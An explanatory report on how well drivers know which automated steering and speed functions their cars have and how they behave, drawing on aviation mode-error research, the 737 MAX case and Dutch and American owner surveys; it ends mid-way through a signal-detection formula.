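# Do drivers know what their car can do by itself? Awareness of automated steering and speed functions, and the manuals and dashboard notices meant to create it

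## How a car can steer or change speed without its driver knowing

Driver-assistance systems, which researchers often call ADAS (advanced driver-assistance systems), warn the driver or help with steering, braking or speed, while the driver stays responsible for the driving. They are now common in new cars, but many drivers do not know which functions their car has, which are on, or where they stop working. The evidence comes from surveys of owners, experiments on roads and in simulators, tests of dashboard signals, studies of owner's manuals, and crash records. Regulators have started to specify what a car must show its driver. These findings and rules are hard to understand without distinguishing between several similar functions.

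### The functions

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) describes a simple version as a loop in which sensors measure the gap and the software compares it with the gap the driver chose. The car slows if the gap is too short and speeds up if it is too long, and then the loop repeats. Only some versions can stop the car and start it moving again.

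Two functions can steer the car, and people easily confuse them. Lane keeping assistance (LKA) steers briefly to stop the car drifting out of its lane. According to the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025), a US guide for people who teach drivers about these systems, LKA reacts only when the car approaches or crosses a lane line or road edge. A careful driver on a wide road might go months without feeling it. Lane centring, while active, steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane.

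Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes by itself when a collision seems imminent. The European Union's legal definition, on EUR-Lex, covers both avoiding the collision and making it less severe. Speed-limit assistance determines the limit, for example from road signs, and, depending on the design, warns the driver, pushes back through the accelerator pedal or changes the car's speed.

| Function | What it controls | For how long | What starts it |
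| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACC | Speed and distance to the vehicle ahead | Until the driver cancels it or its conditions end | The driver |
| LKA | Steering | A brief correction | The car, when it nears a line or edge |
| Lane centring | Steering | Continuously | The driver |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes | The emergency only | The car |
| Speed-limit assistance | A warning, the pedal or the speed itself | While the limit applies | The car, when it detects a limit |

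Drivers cannot learn much from the names on the dashboard. The National Academies list "Lane Tracing Assist" as a name in use for four different functions: lane departure warning (which does not steer), LKA, lane centring, and lane centring combined with ACC. Six organisations, including the motoring club AAA and the standards body SAE International, have recommended a common set of names in Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion*, saying that carmakers' terms vary widely and often seem chosen more for marketing than for clarity.

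Engineers also sort combinations of functions into levels, on a scale that SAE publishes. In partial automation, or Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed continuously, but the driver must supervise at all times. In conditional automation, or Level 3, the system drives within set conditions and prompts the driver to take over when those conditions end. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, calls them driver control assistance systems (DCAS) and distinguishes them from systems at Level 3 or above, which alone may let the driver disengage from driving. The difference can be hard for the driver to feel, because the wheel turns and the car follows the lane at both levels. In a car that offers both, a driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may stop supervising a system that requires supervision.

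### What a driver can get wrong

A driver may be wrong about whether the car has a particular function, whether that function is active now, or what it will do next. A driver can make any one of these mistakes without making the others.

Ownership awareness is knowing whether one's car has a given function. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed American owners whose cars had both ACC and LKA as standard, and 17.1% said that they had no ACC and 29.4% that they had no LKA. A mode is a state of the system that determines what the car controls and what the driver must do. Mode awareness is knowing which functions are active now and what they leave to the driver. In the UNECE rules, a system is either off or on, and when on it is either active or in stand-by. In stand-by, the driver has asked for help but the system is not currently steering or changing speed. Drivers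 predict what will happen next from their mental model, the working idea a person has of what a system does, when it acts and when it fails.

Writers on the subject often call all of this mode confusion. Mohammad and colleagues use the phrase both for drivers who misjudge what their car's automation can do and for drivers who overlook a mode entirely. Below, it means only believing the car is in one mode when it is in another. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer status light may help a driver who knows about lane centring and wrongly thinks it is on, but will probably do little for someone who has never heard of lane centring and does not know what the light stands for.

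### Where the idea came from

The study of these mistakes began with pilots. According to Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, crews started to report mode errors on computerised flight decks in the late 1980s. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, shaped the field. It borrowed the idea of a mode error from earlier research on devices such as word processors, where the term meant acting in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. On those devices, nothing could go wrong unless the user pressed a key.

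Sarter and Woods argued that this notion no longer covered the problem. An aircraft's flight management system could change mode without a command from the crew at that moment, because the plane had reached a target altitude or because the pilot was about to put it into an unsafe configuration. The pilot's mistake could then be failing to step in because nothing seemed to have changed. They used the term "automation surprises" for the resulting moments when the aircraft did something the crew did not expect. They also quoted the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, who listed the most common questions on such a flight deck as what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. To these they added the question of how the crew had ended up in that mode.

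Their evidence included an experiment in which twenty airline pilots flew a scripted mission in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, and so did not disconnect it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he had just been following the standard procedure. Fourteen thought they could leave the automatic approach mode in at least one way that would not work. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the scenario to expose gaps in knowledge, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often such errors happen on ordinary flights. Still, these pilots had formal training on aircraft systems, whereas a driver may get no training on the car's systems.

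The basic advice has changed little since then. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) ask designers to show the current mode, what the system does in it, and which conditions will change the mode.

### Why modes multiply

A car's mode is not simple to show, because the car is in several modes at once. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995) point out in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* that each component of a complex machine has its own set of modes, and that the state of the whole machine is the list of all the modes active at that moment. If ACC, LKA and lane centring can each be off, in stand-by or active, the car has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. A fourth function with the same three states raises the total to 81.

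Design rules exclude some of the 27 combinations. If a maker lets lane centring be active only while ACC is active, that excludes the six combinations in which lane centring is active and ACC is off or in stand-by, counting all three states of LKA. If LKA also never corrects the steering while lane centring is doing so, that excludes one more and leaves 20. Another maker's rules may leave a different set of 20, or only 12.

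A driver doesn't need to remember all 20 states, and for most purposes needs to know only whether the car is steering and whether it is controlling speed. But several combinations are alike in these respects now and differ thirty seconds later. For example, the steering wheel feels free whether LKA is off or in stand-by, but it will move when the car comes near a line only if LKA is in stand-by.

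### How automation becomes hidden

Hidden automation is a function that can steer a car or change its speed when the driver does not know the function is present or on. Drivers can be unaware of it for several reasons, which tend to occur together.

A default-on function is active whenever the car starts, unless the driver switches it off. Speed-limit assistance in new European cars comes back at every start, even if the driver turned it off on the last trip. Because drivers don't have to turn such a function on, they miss the most natural occasion to learn that it exists. Level 2 systems under the UNECE rules, by contrast, are off at every engine start, whatever the driver chose before, and only a deliberate action turns them on. One car can easily have both kinds, so its driver would be wrong to assume that nothing happens until they press something, or that the car always keeps their earlier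 settings.

Functions can also stop without the driver stopping them. Lane centring, for example, may drop to stand-by where the lane markings have worn away. The UNECE rules require an immediate notice when a system detects that it has passed one of its limits. They also accept limits that the system cannot detect, provided that the maker documents them and satisfies the approval authority that safety does not suffer, so a driver may get no notice when the system passes one of these. The notice of a change to stand-by can in general be purely visual, perhaps a symbol that changes colour, and a driver who is watching the road may miss it. The rules require an additional sound or vibration if a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally. The rules also require makers to prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active, which suggests that a system may start steering again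 without the driver pressing anything.

When one control serves several functions, its effect can depend on circumstances the driver is not thinking about. Sarter and Woods give the example of a crash at Bangalore, where the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was, apparently without his realising it, within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Because of this, the selection also put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle, which the crew discovered ten seconds before impact. Cars have milder versions of this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2023) summarises a proposal about a single control that turns on both lane centring and assisted lane changes. On a road that qualified for lane changes, both functions went to stand-by. On any other road, only lane centring came on, and a driver who then reached a qualifying road had to operate the control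 again. GlobalAutoRegs also records that an amendment to clarify the sequence took effect in January 2024.

In a Level 2 car under the UNECE rules, a driver who brakes harder than the system cancels its speed control until they take a separate action to restore it, but if the driver presses the accelerator, the speed control resumes afterwards.

A setting can stay in force after the person who chose it hands the car to someone else. The same rules require the system to signal a change in the detected speed limit with a sound or a vibration, but they let a driver turn that signal off permanently. If the new limit is below the current maximum speed, the system lowers that maximum by itself, unless the maker has added a step in which the driver confirms the change. So if one member of a household turns off an annoying chime, the car may later slow down without a sound while another is driving.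 The distance that ACC keeps can also carry over from one driver to the next. Sarter and Woods noticed the same difficulty when two pilots share a cockpit, where the effect of one pilot's input may depend on what the other did earlier.

Software updates are another way a car could come to steer or change speed without its driver knowing, though this claim is based more on reasoning than on measurement. A maker that can change a car's software can add a function, or alter the conditions in which an existing one acts, without changing the printed manual. The UNECE rules define an identification number for the software that matters to a system's approval. An inspector may be able to use this number to find out which version a car has, but a driver could not learn from it that lane centring now works on more roads than before.

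Finally, some functions act so rarely that drivers don't learn about them. Automatic emergency braking, for example, may not activate for years. Sarter and Woods observed that well-engineered automation works in routine situations, so its problems appear in complicated ones, which any one person seldom meets. They also found "inert knowledge" in a few pilots, who could describe the automation correctly after the flight but had failed to use that knowledge during it. A driver who once read a paragraph about emergency steering probably has, at best, the same kind of knowledge.

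### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of hidden automation comes from an aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not tell the vast majority of the plane's pilots that MCAS existed. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 assured an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that references to MCAS could be removed from the crew operations manual because it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed to the removal.

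A few hours earlier that day, Boeing had approved a redesign that let MCAS act in a wider range of conditions, including lower speeds. This weakened the argument for leaving MCAS out of the manual, which was that it would hardly ever act. The committee found no evidence showing whether the pilot who wrote to the FAA knew about the redesign.

MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. It pushed the nose down more than twenty times on the first flight and four times on the second, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such an event as a familiar stabiliser fault within four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic".

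The missing page does not fully explain both crashes. Pilots' unions had learned of MCAS by the time of the second, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blames the design, the testing and the regulator. Cars have nothing quite like MCAS, but the comparison holds for the reasoning that a function need not be explained to the person at the controls if it rarely acts. When it does act, that person has very little time to work out what is happening and no name for it.

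### A borrowed car on a narrow road

Suppose a woman borrows her brother's car. On a narrow country road she moves towards the verge to make room for an oncoming van, and the steering wheel pulls her back towards the middle.

The pull may come from LKA. The European rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a correction only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally, but a deliberate move towards the verge can look much like a drift to a camera. If LKA is the cause, the pull will be brief and happen near a painted line. She should hold the wheel firmly and keep to her chosen path. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), emergency lane-keeping systems need not work where there are no lane markings, and at a dashed line they need only warn. LKA is therefore a less likely explanation on an unmarked road, but still possible, since a maker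 may exceed the minimum and fit a system that detects the road edge.

The pull may come from lane centring, which would keep steering her back to the middle of the lane, roughly where the van is. She should steer past the van and then switch the function off. If the car meets the UNECE rules for Level 2 systems, the system was off when she started the engine, so her brother's choices from yesterday cannot be why it is on. More likely she pressed a button for cruise control a few miles back and got steering as well. She can overpower it, because the rules cap the force she needs at 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

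A third possibility is an emergency steering function, which UNECE (2018) defines as one that detects a potential collision and steers for a limited time. In that case, there may be something at the verge that she has not seen, such as a cyclist without lights. She should brake and look, because holding firmly to her own path, which was right for LKA, could now be the worst thing to do.

The car might also be correcting its own steering. The rules call this a corrective steering function and define it, in the text GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, as a short change of steering angle in response to signals from the car's own sensors. A gust of wind or loose gravel under one side of the car could plausibly trigger it, and the sensible response is to ease off the accelerator.

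A sloping road, a rut or a front tyre going flat can also pull a car to one side when no automated function is involved. If the pull continues on a level stretch with all automated functions switched off, the driver should stop and look at the tyres.

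## How many drivers know which functions their car has

In most surveys about driver-assistance systems, drivers report which functions their car has and whether they use them. These questions cannot measure whether drivers know which functions their car has. A driver who has never noticed the car's lane centring will say the car doesn't have it, as will a driver whose car has none, so the researcher records both cars as lacking it.

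Surveys that rely on drivers to report which functions their car has miss the drivers who don't know. Suppose 100 cars have lane centring, 60 of their drivers know this, and 54 of those 60 use it. A questionnaire would count only 60 cars with the function and put usage at 90%. The real rate is 54%, because the other 40 cars have it too. A larger sample would not correct this error. AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and experiences with advanced driver assistance systems* used a web survey of 3,466 people that covered buying, renting and borrowing cars, but their answers alone cannot show how many of them drove a car with adaptive cruise control without knowing it.

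Harms and Dekker (2017), in *ADAS*, pointed out that questionnaires asking drivers which functions their car has assume that drivers know. Researchers can check each answer against a record of the car's equipment, but good records are hard to get. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) describes an analysis of 138,899 vehicles in fatal crashes, in which researchers looked up identification numbers in a US government database to find vehicles with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance or lane centring as standard or as an option. A match does not prove that the car has the function, because the first buyer may have declined the option. The database also misses many cars from before 2017 that have one of these functions.

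Dutch researchers have used licence plates to look up the specifications of each car. The American surveys described below include only owners of models that have the function as standard.

### Licence plates in the Netherlands

For *Addressing the awareness gap*, Harms, Bingen and Steffens (2020) surveyed 1,355 Dutch business drivers and used their plate numbers to compare their answers with their cars' specifications. Many did not know which functions their cars had. Those who knew about a function generally said they used it.

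Awareness varied widely between functions. In *How often do people use ITS/ADAS provisions in their vehicles?*, a survey by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, almost all drivers whose cars had conventional cruise control (1,276 cars) or built-in navigation (750) knew it. Of the 267 drivers whose cars had emergency braking, fewer than half knew, so at least 134 were unaware that their car could brake by itself.

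According to SWOV, fewer than one in ten drivers had a car with adaptive cruise control, and the same was true of lane departure warning, traffic sign recognition and distance warning. Among drivers whose cars had these functions, a large majority knew about traffic sign recognition, but very few knew about the other three. Each group contains fewer than about 135 people, so even exact percentages would be rough estimates.

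SWOV did not find the results very worrying for road safety. It reasoned that emergency braking works whether or not the driver knows about it, and that the other functions mainly provide comfort. The point about braking is fair, but it does not consider how a driver reacts when the car brakes unexpectedly.

Harms and colleagues also found drivers who made the opposite mistake, claiming a function that their car lacked according to its specifications. The functions' names probably explain part of this. According to a factsheet on the same survey, also called *ADAS* (2017), drivers found it particularly hard to tell a system that warns from one that intervenes. A driver whose car only beeps when it reaches the lane line may well report that it steers itself.

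The sample limits how widely these results apply. According to the factsheet, business drivers' cars are relatively new and expensive, and more likely than the average Dutch car to have such functions, so these drivers had probably encountered them more often than most people. The specifications were also incomplete. For example, they did not show whether a car had intelligent speed adaptation, a form of speed-limit assistance.

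A later and larger survey gives numbers for both kinds of mistake. For Rijkswaterstaat's *Onderzoek rijtaakondersteunende systemen (ADAS) 2023* (2023), commissioned by the Dutch agency for roads and waterways, researchers questioned owners of cars built from 2017 on. They could match 2,110 of the cars, by licence plate, with a commercial database of equipment. Respondents saw a short explanation of each function where it needed one. The results for ACC, weighted to represent Dutch drivers of such cars, were these:

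| | Driver thought the car had ACC | Driver did not think so | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACC in the database | 373 | 47 | 420 |
| No ACC in the database | 542 | 1,148 | 1,690 |

Of the 420 owners with ACC, 89% knew they had it, but 32% of the owners without it thought they had it too. Because cars without ACC were far more common, only 41% of the 915 owners who claimed ACC had it according to the database. Owners' answers alone would have put ACC in 43% of the cars, compared with 20% in the database. Self-report can therefore overstate how common a function is and also miss owners who don't know they have it.

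Some of the 542 were probably right, because the database recorded optional equipment for only about 70% of makes (Ford and Fiat were among the exceptions) and could not always distinguish ACC from ordinary cruise control. Rijkswaterstaat therefore treats its figures as upper bounds on the real gap. But drivers do sometimes claim functions they lack, as one result that doesn't depend on the database shows. In the wider sample, 30% said their car had a speed assistant that warns the driver, although according to Rijkswaterstaat no car at the time officially had an active system of the kind the survey defined.

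Across all 14 functions that the researchers could check, drivers recognised 73% of the functions their cars had, up from 66% in 2022. Rijkswaterstaat's *Monitor Rijtaakautomatisering (ADAS)* (2023) also reports that more people knew what their car had than in 2018. However, the share of absent functions that drivers correctly called absent fell from 75% to 71%, so drivers were saying yes more often whether or not their car had the function. Perhaps these functions have become common enough that people assume they have them, in which case part of the improvement comes from a change in how they guess. The agency has repeated the survey every year since 2021, most recently for *Onderzoek rijtaakondersteunende systemen (ADAS) 2025* (2026).

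### American owners of cars with both functions

Mohammad and colleagues wanted to know how sure drivers were as well as how often they were right. They used a Consumer Reports guide to standard safety equipment to list the 137 models, from 30 makes, that had both ACC and LKA on every version. In the summer of 2025 they recruited drivers through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Of the 2,821 people who started the survey, they excluded 907 who had no valid licence or drove a car from before model year 2021, and 427 whose car was not on the list. That left 1,487 drivers, about a third of whom drove a Toyota or a Honda.

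Each respondent read brief explanations of ACC and LKA, said whether the car had each function, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They then ticked reasons for being confident or doubtful. Half finished the survey in 189 seconds or less.

Every car on the list should have had both functions, so every "no" counted as a mistake. Drivers answered "no" 254 times for ACC (17.1%) and 437 times for LKA (29.4%). The researchers suggest that drivers know ACC better because it has been on the market longer and varies less between makes. It may also matter that drivers have to switch ACC on, while LKA can go unnoticed until the car drifts.

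The researchers report the difference between the two functions as an odds ratio of 0.39. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. For ACC, 82.9% of answers were right and 17.1% were wrong, which gives odds of about 4.85. For LKA, 70.6% were right and 29.4% were wrong, which gives odds of about 2.40. Dividing 2.40 by 4.85 gives a crude odds ratio of about 0.50. Drivers were 85% as likely to be right about LKA as about ACC (70.6 divided by 82.9), so an odds ratio of 0.50 does not mean they were half as likely.

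The crude ratio is closer to 1 than the published 0.39 because it pools everybody. Mohammad and colleagues instead estimated how the odds change for a given driver when the question moves from ACC to LKA. Some people know their cars well and tend to get both answers right, so the researchers gave each respondent a separate baseline, which statisticians call a random intercept. They also held model year and other measured differences constant. An invented example with two equally large groups of drivers shows what pooling does:

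| | Right about ACC | Right about LKA | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive drivers | 98% | 95% | 0.39 |
| Inattentive drivers | 68% | 45% | 0.39 |
| Both groups pooled | 83% | 70% | 0.48 |

The odds fall by the same factor in both groups, but the attentive drivers are so close to 100% that their percentage drops by only three points. Averaging the percentages makes the effect look smaller. The published figure therefore describes a difference within one person, while 0.50 describes the sample as a whole. The plain percentages are the right figures for estimating how many drivers are unaware.

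### How far to trust the 17% and the 29%

A guide to car models may not match the car a person drives. This guide dates from May 2021, but some of the cars were as new as model year 2025. The researchers describe the guide as neither a scientifically curated dataset nor a verified record of each car. If it listed a function that a car lacked, a driver who correctly said the car didn't have it was counted as mistaken.

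Suppose that 5% of the cars listed in the catalogue as having LKA really lacked it, and that all their drivers said so. The share of unaware drivers among the remaining cars would then be about 26% instead of 29.4%. With errors in 10% of cars, it would be about 22%. The ACC figure is more sensitive to such errors and would drop from 17.1% to about 13% or 8%. Even if the catalogue were fairly inaccurate, the finding that many owners don't know about LKA would still hold, but the exact rate for ACC might not.

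The design also couldn't detect drivers who wrongly claimed a function, because every car on the list was supposed to have both. A driver who assumed that any recent car has LKA therefore counted as aware. If 32% of the American drivers who didn't know had guessed yes, the rate at which Dutch drivers without ACC claimed to have it, then the 70.6% who were right about LKA would consist of about 57% who knew and 14% who guessed correctly. This is only an illustration, since the Dutch figure is an upper bound and concerns another function in another country. Still, the share of drivers who didn't know whether their car had LKA may be higher than 29.4%, even if the catalogue makes that figure too high as a count of wrong answers.

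The survey panel also skewed young. Just over a third of respondents were under 35, whereas people aged 18 to 34 account for less than 10% of recent new-car registrations in the United States, according to market data that the researchers cite. (Their discussion gives 34.4% as the share aged 44 or younger, but in their table 34.4% is the share under 35, and 62% were 44 or younger.) This probably does little harm by itself, because age had no clear relation to accuracy. A bigger concern is that people who take online surveys for money are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the average car owner. Mohammad and colleagues think awareness may be lower among owners in general than in their sample.

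### Confidence, model year and age

Respondents were slightly more confident about LKA than ACC, although they got LKA wrong more often. For LKA, 77.5% were very or fully confident in their answer, compared with 73.4% for ACC. In total, 1,152 people were confident about LKA but only 1,050 were right, so at least 102 were both confident and wrong. These drivers are hard to reach, because someone who is sure their car has no LKA has no reason to look it up.

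For both functions, the more confident drivers were, the more often they were right. Mohammad and colleagues also conclude that highly confident drivers were overconfident, based on matching the five-point confidence scale to the percentage of right answers. That matching is shaky because a driver who ticks "very confident" has not named a percentage, but the comparison between the two functions does not depend on it.

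Accuracy rose with model year. About 61% of owners of 2021 cars were right about whether their car had LKA, against more than 90% of owners of 2025 cars. (The paper's discussion calls this nearly a doubling, but it is an increase of about half.) For ACC, accuracy rose from about 80% to 94%. The researchers think that newer cars may have clearer displays and more standardised functions. This is plausible, but their data cannot rule out other explanations. If some versions of a model gained LKA only after 2021, for example, the guide would be wrong more often about older cars, and accuracy would seem to rise even if drivers in every year knew their cars equally well. Owners of older cars are also more likely to have bought them used, which the survey did not ask about.

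Drivers who had used their car for more years were more confident in their answers, but not measurably more accurate (the odds ratio per step was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.21). An owner may form a belief about the car early and then become surer of it, whether or not it is right.

Age and gender made no clear difference to accuracy either. The odds ratio was 1.02 for women compared with men (interval 0.79 to 1.31) and 1.06 for each step up through six age groups (interval 0.95 to 1.18). These results do not rule out a difference. Over five steps, the age interval is consistent with the oldest group having anywhere from about three-quarters to more than twice the odds of the youngest. But the results do suggest that a campaign aimed only at older drivers, or only at women or men, would miss most of the people who don't know which functions their car has.

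Drivers whose main trip was dropping off or picking up were right more often than commuters, and people who drove more in the dark were less confident. The researchers tested many such variables, so one or two of these patterns could be due to chance. Together, the measured characteristics explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy, while lasting differences between individuals that the survey did not measure explained another 30%.

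### Whether the reasons drivers gave are causes

Mohammad and colleagues asked respondents why they were confident or doubtful, and compared the reasons given by those who were right and those who were wrong. Drivers who were confident and right mostly said they had used the function (785 for ACC and 787 for LKA). They were also more likely than confident drivers who were wrong to tick a dealer's explanation, and less likely to tick "I don't know". Doubtful drivers who were right tended to find the name confusing or, mainly for ACC, the car's feedback unclear. Doubtful drivers who were wrong tended to say they had never tried the function or had received no information about it.

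Some of these reasons follow from the driver's answer rather than explain it, so the list doesn't establish that getting people to try a function once would make them aware of it. A driver who believes the car has no LKA will say they have never tried it, whatever led to the belief. Similarly, only a driver who thinks the car has ACC can report having used it. Awareness of ACC may even come before use, because a driver normally has to know about the function to switch it on. Drivers can, however, discover LKA by feeling a tug at the wheel.

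Another problem is that respondents who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 saw only the reasons for confidence, and everyone else saw only the reasons for doubt. A doubtful driver therefore could not report that a dealer had explained everything. As a result, the data can't be used for the most useful comparison, between the share of drivers who were right among all those who got an explanation and the share among all those who did not.

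Interest in cars could also explain the whole pattern. An enthusiast asks the dealer questions and tries every button, but would probably know what the car has without the dealer. The overlap between functions fits this explanation. Among drivers who were right about LKA, 89% of those who cited using ACC also cited using LKA, compared with 75% of the whole group. The researchers suggest that awareness carries over from one function to the other, but a general habit of trying functions would produce the same overlap.

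Complaints about names and feedback are more informative, because a driver can answer "yes" without finding the name confusing. But a name can only confuse people who have come across it, which may be why this complaint was more common among drivers who answered correctly.

Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations, and they want further tests of the remedies they propose, such as a demonstration at delivery or a prompt on the first suitable drive. A dealer could test the demonstration by showing LKA to a random half of buyers and asking all of them a month later whether their car has it.

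The same caution applies to the earlier Dutch finding that drivers who know about a function usually use it. SWOV quotes the researchers as expecting that more awareness would increase use, though not necessarily by the same amount. Drivers must know about ACC to use it on purpose, but those who already know may be the ones who wanted it, so telling the rest might increase use much less.

### New and used cars

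Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2023), in *New and used vehicle buyers’ awareness, understanding, and trust*, compared buyers of new and used cars from model years 2016 to 2019, all of which had the functions as standard. Buyers of new cars were consistently more aware of the functions, in analyses that adjusted for age, gender, how important buyers considered the technology, and how well they thought the seller had explained it.

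*Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022), a summary from IIHS, the US insurers' research institute that ran the study, reports that 84% of 402 new-car buyers knew their car had blind spot warning, compared with 72% of 362 used-car buyers. If the two groups were random samples, the 12-point gap would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. Blind spot warning does not steer or brake, so a driver who is unaware of it misses a warning light or sound but will not feel an unexpected pull at the wheel. Because the sample again contained only cars with the functions as standard, the study could not identify buyers who wrongly believed their car had one.

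People who bought a 2017 car used have usually had it for less time than those who bought the same model new, which could explain some of the gap. However, Mohammad and colleagues found no clear relation between years of use and accuracy in their sample, which counts against this explanation. The gap could also come from what sellers tell each group, which a later section discusses.

Second-hand buying could explain part of the steep rise by model year in Mohammad and colleagues' survey, if more owners of older cars bought them used. Reagan and colleagues' result suggests roughly how much. Even if every 2021 car in Mohammad and colleagues' survey had been bought used and every 2025 car new, the 12-point gap between used and new buyers would account for less than half of the rise of about 30 points for LKA, assuming that the gap for LKA is similar to the one for blind spot warning. The rest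 would have to come from the cars themselves, errors in the guide, or something that neither survey measured.

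## What drivers think the functions can do

A driver who knows the car has lane centring may still be wrong about when it works. Researchers usually measure this by describing a function, asking drivers what it can do, and checking the answers against an owner's manual or a test of the car. Owners do poorly in most of these studies, and do little or no better than other drivers in the studies that compare the two groups.

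### What happens when the driver turns the wheel

The newest detailed results are from Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. Between August 2023 and March 2024, they surveyed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars with partial automation. All said they used the system at least sometimes.

At the time, lane centring in Ford and Nissan cars stayed on while the driver steered within the lane. In Tesla and GM cars it switched off when the driver steered. In GM cars it came back on only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and the system could detect the lane lines. The owners watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other and said how their own system would respond.

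In all four groups, most owners thought lane centring would stay on, which was right for Ford and Nissan but wrong for Tesla and GM. Ford owners were right somewhat more often than Nissan owners, but the pattern of answers was similar in every group. Many of the owners who answered correctly therefore probably knew little about their own car and had a general expectation that happened to fit it. A Tesla owner who wrongly expects lane centring to stay on might steer away from a lorry, relax their grip and wait for help from a system that has switched itself off.

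Mueller and colleagues also asked how long each system let the driver keep both hands off the wheel:

| System | Designed for hands-free driving on some roads | Owners who thought it allowed 30 seconds or longer | Owners who said they never used it hands-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 45% | 19% |
| GM Super Cruise | Yes | 34% | 25% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes | 47% | 22% |
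| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 38% | 33% |

Some owners overestimated what their system allowed, and others underestimated it. GM owners were the least likely to think that their system allowed long hands-free driving, although it did. Some of the Tesla and Nissan answers may reflect the wording of the question, because a system can "let" a driver take both hands off the wheel in the sense that no warning sounds for a while, even if the maker forbids it.

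These owners probably knew more than most. To get into the survey, they had to look at a picture of a dashboard and find the set speed, the sign that the car had detected a vehicle ahead, and the sign that it was helping to steer. The task ruled out 1,491 people, the same number that passed all the screening. Some of those who failed may not have owned such a car, but others were presumably owners who couldn't read their own display.

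### Confident and wrong

*Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, tested 2,529 American adults on adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping assist between February and April 2023. It compared the quarter with the best scores and the quarter with the worst. Both groups mostly understood what ACC is for, but they differed in how well they knew its limits. They rated their own knowledge about equally, and the worst-scoring quarter trusted the functions more. Ownership was also similar, though slightly more people in the worst-scoring quarter owned a car with ACC.

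The researchers also sorted people into four groups by knowledge and confidence. Those with weak knowledge and high confidence reported using ACC and LKA more often than any other group, and rated themselves as safer and more confident drivers. They were also slightly older than the others, and men were overrepresented in both confident groups. Knowledge was rated relative to the other respondents, so we can't tell from this how many drivers fall below some safe level of knowledge. But the result suggests that the drivers most likely to encounter a limit of ACC include many who don't expect it.

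It also means that surveys in which drivers rate their own understanding are of little use. In *Choosing a new vehicle*, the road safety charity Brake published a British survey in which 36.9% of drivers said they understood what all the listed safety features do, and another 44.8% said they understood most of them. Judging by the American results, these drivers may know no more than the rest.

### How little owning adds

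DeGuzman and Donmez, in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 102 owners of cars with ACC or LKA and 262 people who had neither function and had never used one. The survey ran in the United States and Canada from April 2020 to January 2021. Participants judged whether statements about the systems were true and whether the systems would have difficulty in particular situations, with 51 items about ACC and 38 about LKA. They answered yes, no or "I don't know" and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

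A right answer earned points equal to the confidence rating, a wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. DeGuzman and Donmez then converted the total to a percentage, from 0% (every answer wrong, with full confidence) to 100% (every answer right, with full confidence). Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would score 50%.

| | Owners | Non-owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
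| Score for ACC | 55.7% | 53.3% |
| Score for LKA | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Telling true from false capabilities, ACC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Telling true from false capabilities, LKA | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average ACC owner was only about 11% of the way from admitting complete ignorance to a perfect score. This somewhat understates what owners know, because the score also drops when people are right but unsure. The last two rows avoid this problem. The figure of 0.62 means that, given one thing ACC can do and one it can't, an owner would lean more towards "it can" for the true capability about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the differences between owners and non-owners in the table is clearly more than chance.

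Owners did differ in how ready they were to believe that the system could do something. DeGuzman and Donmez measured this with a standard formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

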